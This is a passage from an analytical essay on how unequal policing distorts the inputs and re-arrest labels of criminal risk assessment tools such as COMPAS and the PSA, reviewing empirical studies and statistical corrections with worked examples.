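Rose's study is good evidence that a marker can have a much higher f in one group, but weak evidence that closer surveillance is the reason. Everyone in the supervised group was under broadly the same rules. Officers recommended revocation equally often for Black and non-Black probationers who had broken the same kind of rule, and Black officers cited Black probationers for administrative violations as often as other officers did. The racial gap in violations was about as large for failed drug tests, which a computer system schedules, as for missed meetings, which an officer could ignore. Rose concludes that differences in behaviour and circumstances,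 such as having less money for fees, matter more than biased officers, though these comparisons would not reveal a bias that all officers shared.

The rules on fees and fines were the worst predictors of re-offending. After the reform, 36% of Black probationers who were not arrested had a violation for non-payment, compared with 13% of those who were arrested. Part of that difference is timing, because unpaid fees build up late in probation, after the people most likely to be arrested already have been. But in simulations that removed the effect of timing, Black men who failed to pay were still less likely to re-offend than those who paid. Enforcing the drug rules instead of the fee rules would have caught 2 to 3 percentage points more of the Black men who went on to re-offend, and imprisoned 12 points fewer of those who did not.

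Rose points to similar results from Kansas, which ended supervision after prison for some low-risk people. The racial gap in returns to prison closed, and new felony convictions did not rise.

### Sorting the markers

The main problem with records of violent crime with a victim is a low d. Heavy patrols do not mean that police solve more robberies, so a heavily patrolled group can have the lower d for these offences. A clean record is then less reassuring in that group.

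Unpaid fees are at the other extreme, as the North Carolina study shows. Other technical violations are harder to place. Missed meetings and drug violations predicted future offending better than unpaid fees did, but most combinations of rules still separated future offenders from others less well among Black men than among non-Black men. Missed court dates, which the Public Safety Assessment counts, resemble missed meetings more than unpaid fees, though money and transport probably affect them too. Rose did not study missed court dates. A revocation may also raise a person's later Public Safety Assessment score for new criminal arrest, by 2 points if the jurisdiction counts the resulting time in custody as an earlier sentence to incarceration.

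For drug possession and disorder, the answer depends on which outcome the model predicts. If it predicts any re-arrest, a past drug arrest is a record of relevant conduct, and more patrols raise d. The less-policed group's records are then less informative, although the re-arrest label is also distorted. If the model predicts violence, an arrest for carrying drugs is mostly a spurious record, because many people who use drugs never become violent. More patrols then raise f faster than d, and precision falls in the more-policed group. The Seattle comparison of drug sellers with drug arrests makes a large difference in exposure plausible, but it did not track who later became violent, so this part of the argument rests on the model and not on a direct test.

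Pending charges can belong to either kind, depending on the charge. Age belongs to neither, since it does not depend on police contact.

If a tool uses both drug arrests and violent convictions, giving more weight to the convictions would reduce the wrong flags that come from drug arrests, but it would also make the score depend more on whether the local police solve robberies.

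## Do tests on real data show the loss?

The North Carolina reform let Rose observe the behavior of people whom judges would otherwise have jailed. Researchers can rarely do this. They usually take people who have a risk score and check for new arrests over the next year or two. Neil and Zanger-Tishler found that most research on algorithmic bias in risk assessment instruments effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. If arrest is a biased measure, researchers can miss the loss of precision that Pollanen predicts, or even find a gain.

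### How re-arrest can reverse a comparison

Suppose that a new offence leads to arrest a fifth of the time in the less-policed group from the example of missed offences and spurious records, and half the time in the more-policed group that had spurious records.

| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 120 | 444 |
| Flagged people who re-offend | 30 | 66 |
| True precision | 25% | 15% |
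| Chance that re-offending leads to arrest | 20% | 50% |
| Flagged people whom police re-arrest | 6 | 33 |
| Measured precision | 5% | 7.4% |

Someone with only the arrest data would conclude that the flag works better in the more-policed group, when it is actually right much less often there. If nobody is arrested wrongly,

measured precision = true precision × chance that police arrest a flagged re-offender.

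The true precisions differ by a factor of about 1.7, so the order measured from arrests reverses once police are more than about 1.7 times as likely to catch re-offenders in the more-policed group. A smaller gap in the chance of being caught would shrink the measured difference without reversing it.

The likelihood ratio is distorted less. Recall in the more-policed group is still 66%, because police re-arrest 50 of its 100 future offenders and 33 of those 50 have flags. The false positive rate rises slightly, since offenders who escape arrest count as non-offenders. The measured likelihood ratios are 2.6 in the less-policed group and 1.5 in the more-policed one, not far from the true values of 3 and 1.6.

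That only works if police are equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged offenders. Marquette University Law School's *Race and Risk Assessment* (2017) notes that the kind of history that leads to a high score also tends to make someone a "usual suspect" for the police. If police caught 60% of the flagged offenders in the more-policed group and 30% of the unflagged ones, recall would appear to be 80% and the likelihood ratio 1.9. The flag would look stronger than it is because police were watching flagged people more closely.

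### COMPAS and false positives

Pollanen checked the surveillance ceiling against ProPublica's COMPAS data. Black defendants had 3.54 risk factors on average and white defendants had 1.96, a ratio of 1.8. Among people with no violent re-arrest, COMPAS had flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants as high risk for violence, a ratio of 2.9. The false positive rate grew faster than the number of risk factors, as the theorem predicts. Pollanen presents this as an illustration and says it does not identify the effect of surveillance.

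A gap like this can appear even with perfect records. Suppose police record every offence, and in each of two groups, half of the flagged people and a tenth of the unflagged people re-offend. The tool flags 20% of the first group and 50% of the second, because more people in the second group have serious histories.

| Per 1,000 people | Lower-offending group | Higher-offending group |
|---|---|---|
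| Base rate | 18% | 30% |
| Non-offenders flagged | 100 of 820 | 250 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 12.2% | 35.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.9, as in Pollanen's check, even though nobody is over-policed. The count of risk factors cannot separate offending from policing either. Pollanen also does not report recall by race, so the check doesn't test the theorem's assumption that future offenders look alike in both groups.

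### Precision by race

Larson and colleagues published the counts needed for a fuller comparison, and the base rates below come from those counts. They treated medium scores as flags too, which is the main reason their precision for violence is so much lower than Pollanen's.

| | Any re-arrest, Black | Any re-arrest, white | Violent re-arrest, Black | Violent re-arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
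| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% | 62% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 38% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.61 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 2.03 |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 21% | 17% |

Precision is about four points higher for Black defendants on both outcomes, though each gap is slightly less than two standard errors. These data contradict any claim that COMPAS flags in Broward County were followed by re-arrest less often for Black defendants than for white defendants. They don't refute the surveillance ceiling, which compares groups with equal base rates. If Black defendants had the same base rate for violence as white defendants and the flag kept its likelihood ratio of 1.62, its precision for Black defendants would be about 14%, below the 17% for white defendants.

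The lower likelihood ratio is not evidence for the ceiling either, because when two groups have similar precision and different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio, as in the example with perfect records. The same COMPAS cut-off also flags 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants for general recidivism, so it falls at a different point in each group. Comparing whole ROC curves is fairer. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the violence figures in the table imply an AUC of about 0.66 for both races, and the figures for any re-arrest imply about 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. Judged by re-arrest, COMPAS ranks people about equally well in both groups, with little sign of the lower curve that Blackwell's argument predicts for a more-policed group.

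The precision figures for general recidivism are too high for both races because of a mistake in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been re-arrested. This left 998 extra recidivists in the two-year file, 40% more than it should have had, and raised the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affects false positive rates or recall. If it inflated the number of recidivists by the same proportion in both groups, correcting it would lower precision to roughly 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants. The violence file has the same problem, so Pollanen's 17.3% base rate and 47% precision may also be too high.

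### How many hidden re-offenders would change the result?

A modest difference in policing could account for the four-point gap. For any re-arrest, true precision would be equal if police were about 7% more likely to catch a flagged Black re-offender than a flagged white one. For violence, they would have to be about 23% more likely. But in the incident data from 16 states, police made arrests for violence less often when the offender was Black, so correcting the label for violence could widen the gap, with flags on Black defendants still the more precise.

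Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much offences that never led to arrest could change the results of such tests. They assumed that no arrests were mistaken and that the data captured every Black re-offender but missed some white ones. They then calculated the best and worst cases for each measure of fairness, depending on which white defendants were the missed re-offenders.

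If the two races re-offended at the same rate, 12% of white defendants would have re-offended without being re-arrested. Most ways of distributing these hidden re-offenders across risk scores made the racial gaps in precision and error rates larger than the observed ones. The AUC for white defendants, measured at about 0.69, could be between 0.51 and 0.84. If the hidden re-offenders had the same spread of scores as the white defendants who were re-arrested, it would be about 0.74, compared with 0.69 for Black defendants. Re-arrest data would then be concealing a real loss for the more-policed group, but this depends on the assumption of equal offending, which nobody has verified.

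The usual test for racial bias compares re-arrest rates across groups among people with the same score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports that early applications of this test to COMPAS found no evidence of predictive bias by race, only by gender. But Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found that COMPAS would fail the test if 20 white people with a score of 8 were hidden re-offenders, meaning they had re-offended without being re-arrested. When they assumed that at most about a tenth of re-offenders at any score were hidden, 30 hidden re-offenders were enough.

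Missed arrests can also make an unbiased model look biased. A risk model built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 white re-offenders, or 6.9% of all white re-offenders in the data, had escaped arrest. Researchers can't rely on a pass or a fail on this test unless they know how arrest rates differ between the groups.

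*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS is biased as a measure of re-offending, though not of re-arrest, and attributes the bias to using re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending. This is likely true for drug offences, but the incident data from the 16 states do not support it for violence.

### Matching on estimated offending

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much of the distortion reaches the scores. They sampled 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012 and used published formulas to calculate four scores for each: the two arrest scores of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), which British prisons and probation services use. The records lacked some of the VPRAI's inputs, such as employment and length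 of residence.

They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, and found small gaps. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that many tools gain a reputation for objectivity because they give the same prediction to two people with the same age, gender and arrest record. We learn little from the comparison if one of them had to offend more often to build up that record.

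To estimate offences that never led to arrest, they used two national surveys. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving, and about arrests. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks victims about property crime, assault, robbery and sex offences, and whether an arrest followed. For each combination of offence, race, sex and age, they calculated

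estimated offences = recorded arrests ÷ arrest rate.

If a group has 100 arrests for an offence and 5% of such offences lead to arrest, the group committed about 2,000 offences, and 1,900 are missing from the records. People who have never been arrested, and so aren't in the sample, committed some of the missing offences. A parameter λ sets the share of all offences that people in the sample committed.

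The researchers then distributed the missing offences at random within each group, with people who had more arrests for an offence likely to be assigned more of the missing ones. A second parameter, ω, sets how strongly past arrests affect this assignment. The researchers repeated the comparison, matching people on their arrests and estimated missing offences combined. The table gives the average amount by which Black people scored higher, as a percentage of each instrument's full range.

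| Instrument | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new criminal arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The range after matching on offending is therefore about 4.5 to 11 points, up from 0.5 to 2.8. On the PSA's six-step scale for new criminal arrest, 7.1 points is about a third of a step, so roughly one matched pair in three would differ by a full step. The increase was larger for men than for women on every instrument with complete results.

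The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people hardly changed, probably because of missing data. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used white people's rates for every offence except drugs and drunk driving.

### How robust is the Harris County estimate?

Zilka and colleagues varied the settings they could not measure. They set λ at four values between 0.3 and 1, or estimated it from the data, and set ω at four values between 1 and 10. They also changed how they grouped offence counts, how they smoothed the arrest rates, and how many years of past arrests affected the distribution of missing offences. The Black-white gap persisted throughout, and its size depended more on the instrument than on λ or ω. Estimating λ made it slightly smaller. The Hispanic results varied much more.

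They also multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. At five times the original rates, the gap ranged from 8.6 points for OGRS3 to 18.2 for the VPRAI, roughly double the main result. They did not test smaller differences in arrest rates, reasoning that these would not increase harm. But a sensitivity analysis should also show how small the difference must be for the effect to disappear. National surveys may overstate the difference in Harris County as easily as understate it, and for violent offences the local difference could be in the opposite direction.

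The direction of the main result follows almost automatically from the method. If Black people are more likely to be arrested for the same offence, then a Black person and a white person with the same estimated offending will usually have different numbers of arrests, and a score that counts arrests will be higher for the Black person. The study adds an estimate of the size of this difference, given the surveys' arrest rates. It measures feature distortion but does not test whether the scores predict future offending less well.

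*Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), an earlier poster from the same project, comes closer to that question by comparing people with the same PSA score for new criminal arrest. At a given score, Black people had more arrests on average than white people, but at low scores they had fewer estimated offences. At high scores, which matter most for detention, the result for offences was mixed and depended heavily on ω, for which the poster used values as high as 100. No public data exist to estimate ω, so the method cannot yet establish whether a high-risk flag is less reliable for Black people.

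### Federal offenders under supervision

The strongest case that unequal policing does little damage comes from *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016). It studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer. The PCRA scores people from 0 to 18, and up to 9 of these points come from a criminal history section that also counts age. The researchers paired 16,537 Black offenders with white offenders of the same age, sex and offence type, and followed everyone for at least a year. The table gives the percentage re-arrested in each risk category.

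| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Low/moderate | 30 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate | 49 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 62 | 66 | 23 | 19 |

A given score meant nearly the same chance of re-arrest for both races. Black offenders scored 1.1 points higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of that gap.

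The PCRA ranked Black offenders slightly less accurately than white offenders. For any arrest, the AUC was 0.71 for Black offenders and 0.74 for white offenders, a statistically significant difference. The gap for violent arrest was about the same size but did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Under the bell-curve assumption, a flag that wrongly caught 10% of the offenders who were not later arrested would catch about 31% of the Black offenders who were and 36% of the white ones, giving likelihood ratios of 3.1 and 3.6. This gap is in the direction that the surveillance ceiling predicts, but it is far smaller than the thirteenfold gap in Pollanen's numerical example.

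If police records caused the gap, it should be largest for criminal history. The criminal history section predicted any arrest less well for Black offenders (0.69 against 0.73), while the employment section worked about equally well for both races. But the sections on drug and alcohol problems and on social networks also predicted less well for Black offenders, and they do not come mainly from police records, so it isn't clear that surveillance caused the gap.

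Skeem and Lowenkamp considered whether biased records were simply predicting biased arrests. They rejected the idea partly because criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races, and because the other sections of the PCRA improve the prediction. Both reasons rely on arrests as the outcome, so neither can rule out distortion in the arrests themselves. Their better reason is that similar instruments also predict offending reported by the people assessed or by others, although they cite no comparison of that accuracy by race.

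They preferred violent arrest as the outcome because police have less discretion over it, and because about 60% of robbery victims describe a Black attacker, which matches the arrest figures. This is a reasonable defence of using violent arrest, but not of using "any arrest", and drug offences were the most common convictions in their sample. Only 5% of the sample had a conviction for violence, so the results may not carry over to state courts.

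### People whom judges detain

All of these comparisons leave out the people whom judges detained. Judges base that decision partly on the score, so leaving those people out can distort comparisons between groups.

Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 in each group would be violent if released. In the first group, judges detain 20 of the flagged people, including 8 who would have been violent. Of the 80 they release, 12 are violent, so the tool's precision appears to be 15%. In the second group, judges detain 50, including 14 who would have been violent. Of the 50 they release, 6 are violent, so precision appears to be 12%. True precision is 20% in both groups, but the data on released people understate it for both and show a difference between them.

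Pollanen argues that this leaves defenders of the tools with a dilemma. If detained people are much more dangerous, judges can already identify them without an algorithm. If they are not, the released people are a fair sample and the tool does perform poorly. But judges may have used the score to identify the dangerous people, in which case the tool was useful and the data would not show it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, found that field studies rarely discuss this kind of sampling bias or other distortions in how the data were produced.

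### What would a decisive test need?

A test of the loss would need a measure of new offences that doesn't depend on the police. Researchers could interview people after release, along with someone who knows each of them well. The answers would miss some crimes, and people in one group might be less willing to admit offences, so researchers would have to check that the gap between answers and known offences was similar in both groups.

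The test would also have to include people whom judges would normally detain. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, and lenient judges release some people whom stricter ones would detain. Comparing their cases would give outcomes for borderline defendants, though not for those whom every judge detains. A legal reform like North Carolina's can provide outcomes for more defendants.

The studies above compared Black and white people, and none measured exposure to surveillance directly. Race is a poor stand-in for that exposure. With patrol data for each person's neighbourhood, researchers could compare people of the same race who face different levels of policing, but they would need to compare false positive rates at equal recall.

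Such a test would have to be large for violence. Detecting a difference in recall between 40% and 50%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 384 violent re-offenders in each group. At a base rate of 3%, researchers would have to follow and interview about 13,000 released people per group. A test of re-offending of any kind, with a base rate of 30%, would need only about 1,300 people per group, but it would not establish how well the flags work for violence.

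## Can a better model or different data recover the lost signal?

Attempts to repair a risk score usually start with the model, because changing it costs far less than collecting new data.

### Rescaling the scores

Recalibration adjusts scores so that the stated probabilities match what happens. For the younger generation in the Chicago study, it would turn a score of 40% into 21%, which is the share of people with that score whom police arrest. But the same people would still be at the top of the list.

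Pollanen proves that this holds for any recalibration that keeps people in the same order. Let S be the original score, t the threshold, and f any function that gives higher scores higher values. Then S is at least t exactly when f(S) is at least f(t), so a threshold of f(t) on the new scale flags the same people as a threshold of t on the old one. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and so does their ratio:

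likelihood ratio of f(S) at f(t) = likelihood ratio of S at t.

Precision therefore stays the same too.

Some methods, such as isotonic regression, give a range of old scores the same new score. A threshold can no longer separate the people in that range, so the court has fewer options. Reordering the scores can help if people with higher scores are actually safer over some range, but it can't add information that the original score lacks.

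A court that detains everyone above 30% would detain fewer people after this recalibration, and its flags might well be right more often. It could get the same result by raising the threshold on the old scale. Recalibrating each group separately changes how people rank against those in other groups but not against those in their own, so it has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group.

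### A more flexible model

No model, however flexible, can rank people better than the likelihood ratios of their records allow. A flexible model could come closer to that limit than a point score does, but probably not by much. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the statistical method hardly matters when a model has few inputs and plenty of training data, as is usually the case in risk assessment. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, had 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for its nine factors. The company behind COMPAS says that its risk algorithm uses only six variables and that the rest of the questionnaire concerns a person's needs.

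More data can help a tool based on very little data. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System from data on 452 Ohio defendants, and jurisdictions across the country now use it. Retraining it on local cases could well improve it by reducing sampling error, but would not correct for the effect of unequal policing on the records.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs to overcome the limits of the old ones can make predictions worse when the outcome label is distorted.

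Write Y for the true outcome (a new crime) and Y′ for the recorded one (a new arrest). The developer already has some inputs X, such as age and past arrests, and is thinking of adding another, Z. The simple model predicts Y′ from X, and the full model predicts Y′ from X and Z. The researchers compare how well the two models predict the true outcome, using the average squared error:

error of full model − error of simple model = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 × E[Cov(full prediction, Y | X)].

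The part in brackets is the improvement in predicting arrests, which is never negative. It counts against the full model here because using Z makes predictions more varied, and that variation is pure error unless it follows real crime. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions commit more crime. If they don't, the full model is worse at predicting crime, even though it is better at predicting arrest.

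This means that adding a single input to a linear model is certain to increase the error if, among people who look alike on X, the input is related to arrest in one direction and to crime in the other. More broadly, the formula implies that the input increases the error unless the true difference in crime is at least half the difference in arrests. Suppose people from heavily patrolled areas are 20 percentage points more likely to be re-arrested than others of the same age and record. Adding the area to the model then increases the error unless they are also at least 10 points more likely to commit a crime.

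Neighbourhood could easily fail this test. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily patrolled area and the other in a lightly patrolled one. An offence is more likely to lead to arrest where there are more police, so the first man has probably offended less. If past conduct is a guide to future conduct, he is also less likely to offend again. But he is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A model trained on arrests would therefore raise his score for living there, although his lower risk of offending means it should be lower.

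Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this situation. Arrests depend on behaviour and on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood, and behaviour persists over time. They set the strength of each of these links at 0.4, on a scale where every variable has a standard deviation of 1. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give the equations, and working through them for the case where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour produces these figures:

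| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood policing | Correlation with later arrests | Correlation with later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only, trained on arrests | 0.22 | none | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on arrests | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on behaviour | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

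The second model predicts arrests far better than the other two but is almost useless at predicting behaviour, because it relies mostly on where people live. A developer who tested all three against re-arrest would choose the second model and rank the third last, even though the third is best at predicting behaviour.

The researchers then varied how much neighbourhood affects behaviour. The simple model did better when the effect was small. By the same equations, adding neighbourhood reduces the squared error only once the effect reaches about 0.38, nearly as strong as the direct effect of policing on arrests.

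### The test on felony arrests

They also tried this on real records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both models were trained to predict re-arrest. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the full model added whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate share of arrests.

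Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending that fell slightly with age and rose with past arrests. If the arrest was in a high-policing area, a parameter ρ raised or lowered that probability. In this simulation, a 30-year-old with one past arrest outside a high-policing area has a 31% chance of offending. Inside a high-policing area, the chance is 14% if ρ is −1 and 55% if ρ is +1.

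They ran the simulation for values of ρ from −2 to 2 and measured each model's AUC. When ρ was negative, the simple model had the higher AUC. The full model was better only when ρ was sufficiently positive, so adding area to the model did not help even when heavily policed areas had slightly more offending.

The answer therefore depends on the sign and size of ρ, which cannot be estimated from the arrest data. The Seattle evidence makes a negative value plausible for drug offences. The value for violence is harder to judge, because police go partly where violence is, and a district with many arrests may simply have more crime. The simulation also takes the link between past arrests and offending from a regression on re-arrest, so it assumes that this part of the records is sound.

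In their other case study, on health care, the researchers had a measure of the true outcome. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and some scores predict future medical costs as a stand-in for future need. White patients tend to seek more treatment than equally sick Black patients, so costs understate the needs of Black patients. The researchers trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic data. They counted patients as having high needs if they had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients with high needs and selected more Black patients. The data were synthetic, based on real patient records and designed to protect privacy while keeping the statistical relationships.

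The researchers prove that the full model, with its extra inputs, is at least as good as the simple one if the errors in the label are random and unrelated to any of the inputs. Unequal policing causes errors that don't meet this condition, because the chance of an arrest depends on the neighbourhood.

### What a sound label would allow

The third model in the table uses the same two inputs as the second but was trained on behaviour instead of arrests. It gives neighbourhood policing a negative weight, which discounts an arrest record from a heavily patrolled area. So the input that was harmful in the second model is useful if the outcome label is sound.

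*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes this argument about race. Suppose police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, and a model uses past drug arrests to predict violence. If the label measures violence accurately, a developer can include race as an input or fit a separate model for each group. Either way, the model would learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. The paper therefore considers a biased label a much more serious problem than biased features, and suggests arrests for violent crime as a label with less racial bias than drug arrests.

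This is probably the best repair available for distorted features, but one weakness is that arrests for violence are not a neutral label either. In the incident data from 16 states, police were less likely to make an arrest for robbery when the offender was Black. A model trained on such a label could discount records from the more-policed group too heavily, and so understate that group's risk of violence.

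The second weakness is that the gain is small. In the table, the third model's correlation with behaviour is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for past arrests alone. Knowing how heavily police patrolled an area helps to interpret a record, but it does not reveal what the person did. This knowledge corrects comparisons between groups, but it doesn't change the ranking within a group that police watch equally closely. The more-policed group's records remain as uninformative as before.

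### Leaving inputs out

Another proposal is to remove questionable inputs instead of reinterpreting them, by counting only convictions and not arrests or charges. In the more-policed group from the earlier example, 66 of 100 future offenders and 378 of 900 other people had a record. Suppose courts convict in 60% of cases where the person committed the past offence and 20% of cases where they did not.

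| | Future offenders (of 100) | Others (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record | 66 | 378 | 15% |
| Conviction | 35 | 140 | 20% |
| Record without a conviction | 31 | 238 | 12% |

Counting only convictions raises precision from 15% to 20%, but the tool then misses almost half of the future offenders it flagged before. A record without a conviction is barely informative, since 12% of people with such a record go on to offend, close to the base rate of 10%. Keeping both kinds of record and weighting them differently would be better still, provided the model is trained on a sound label. If it is trained on re-arrest, it may give a high weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, simply because they are a sign that police were watching.

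Using convictions also excludes only charges that fail in court, so a proven drug offence would still count in a model of violence. Limiting the record to violent offences removes that problem, but the data then depend more on the local police solving violent crimes.

Removing an under-recorded input can also create new gaps between groups. This often happened in Akpinar and colleagues' models, because without the input they no longer captured real differences. In the foster care data, leaving out health records reversed the gap between publicly and privately insured families. It also increased the share of Black families flagged when the model flagged fewer than about 7% of all families.

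### Charges that did not lead to a conviction

Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how much unproven charges matter in a tool used in San Francisco, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). They looked at the charges that officers list when booking someone into jail. Officers have wide discretion over these charges, with almost no oversight. Prosecutors decide what to file about 48 hours later, but the PSA report is ready within 24 hours, so it relies on the officer's charges.

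In the version San Francisco used, the scores for missing court and for new arrest do not depend on the booking charge. After the scores are calculated, some charges, such as murder or robbery, lead directly to a recommendation against release, and others raise the recommended supervision by one level. A violent charge can also contribute to the flag for new violent arrest.

The researchers collected risk reports on clients of the city's public defender, where Boudin worked, from a pilot between mid-2016 and mid-2017. After removing duplicates and incomplete or unmatched files, they had 1,916 reports linked to court records, and 88.3% of those cases had finished. For each finished case they recalculated the recommendation using only the charges that ended in a conviction.

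| Share of cases | With booking charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Charge rules out a release recommendation | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommended supervision goes up one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Flag for new violent arrest | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. Black defendants were more likely than others to have a charge that ruled out release but did not lead to a conviction (24.5% against 18.1%), and more likely to have an unsupported violence flag (14.5% against 8.2%). Yet the share with a stricter final recommendation was almost the same (27.2% against 27.5%). More Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level because of their scores, so an extra charge could not make their recommendations much stricter. Lum and colleagues warn that if a city made its starting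 recommendations more lenient, the gap in unsupported charges and flags could appear in the final recommendations.

A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was justified. People in jail before trial are more likely to plead guilty, and an inflated charge can shape the plea bargain, so some overcharging will look justified. The researchers also did not count guilty pleas to charges from a defendant's other cases, which could make some justified charges look inflated. When they repeated the analysis without defendants who had pleaded guilty only in other cases, the effect was smaller but similar. The study is evidence that the input is unreliable, but the researchers did not test whether dropping the unproven charges would improve the tool's precision in predicting violence.

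A court also couldn't use this fix as it stands, because nobody knows the convictions until the pretrial period is over. Rerunning the tool after prosecutors file charges would catch some errors, but prosecutors often leave the charges unchanged. Lum and colleagues suggest bringing in a defence advocate earlier, but the police report often doesn't exist yet. They also suggest tracking whether particular officers regularly choose the more serious of two similar charges, which seems more practical because it needs no new information about defendants.

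### Correcting for missing records

Offences that never reached the record can't simply be removed, as unproven charges can. Akpinar and colleagues instead propose a two-step method for estimating their effect. Both steps require m, the share of true entries that made it into the record.

The first step changes how the model trains. Training normally minimises a penalty for wrong predictions. The researchers replace it with

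corrected penalty = (1/m) × penalty with the recorded entry − ((1 − m)/m) × penalty with the entry set to zero.

The recorded entry is correct with probability m and zero otherwise. On average, the first term therefore equals the penalty for the true entry plus (1 − m)/m times the penalty for a zero. The second term subtracts the added penalty for a zero, so the model learns the weights it would have learned from complete records.

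The second step deals with new people whose own records may be incomplete. The method replaces each zero with the average true value among people whose record shows zero. For a single feature this works out as

value for an empty record = average recorded entry × (1 − m) / (m × share of empty records).

Take the earlier example in which half of each group has two past offences, and police have the history of 50% of offenders in the less-policed group and 90% in the more-policed one. An empty record then counts as 0.67 offences in the less-policed group and 0.18 in the more-policed one. The correct weights and these values give the following results:

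| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before correction (truth: 1) | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Average score after correction | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error before correction | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Average squared error after correction | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The correction removes the whole gap in average scores but hardly reduces the error, because it doesn't recover the lost information. It raises the score of everyone with an empty record in the less-policed group by the same amount, since it can't distinguish the third who have offended from the two thirds who have not. A man who has never committed an offence would also get a higher score than an identical man elsewhere because police patrol his area less, and he might reasonably find that hard to accept.

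Akpinar and colleagues tried the correction in their COMPAS experiment with deleted prior offences. It considerably reduced the gaps in who was flagged, and its predictions were about as accurate as an uncorrected model's, or slightly better. Multiple imputation, a standard method that replaces missing data with plausible values, overcorrected. It assigned prior offences to many people who had none, so the group with deleted records was flagged too often. The researchers deleted entries at random within the group, but police do not miss offences at random, so a real application would be harder.

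### Why the records cannot correct themselves

The method depends on knowing m. Suppose 45% of a group has a record. Half the group may have offended, with police recording 90% of those offenders, or 90% may have offended, with police recording half of them. Both possibilities produce the same records, so no amount of such data can show which is true.

Akpinar and colleagues estimate m from the other inputs and the outcome. They train a second model to predict who has a non-zero entry, then average its predictions over the people who have one. The estimate is exact only if the other inputs identify with certainty everyone who has a history, which they rarely do. It worked well when many entries were missing, but when the records were complete it averaged 0.811 instead of 1. In a fully recorded group where half the people have two past offences, that error would make each empty record count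 as about 0.47 offences, when the true number is zero.

This was a favourable test because the outcome was calculated exactly from the true inputs, so in principle it contained the missing information. Real re-arrest is much noisier, and it depends on the same police as the record does.

The detection rate therefore has to come from outside police data. Zilka and colleagues took theirs from national surveys, but they say it is essentially impossible to estimate unobserved offending for individuals. Surveys can support a correction for a group, but this requires a separate rate for each offence and place, because a single assault rate for Tennessee would be wrong for both Memphis and Nashville.

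The method also corrects only for under-recording. To correct for spurious records, a developer would need to know how often people without a relevant past offence have a record anyway. The North Carolina reform provided something close to that for probation violations, but there are few similar experiments for other markers. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, a record in the more-policed group of the example above would still multiply the odds of offending by only 1.57.

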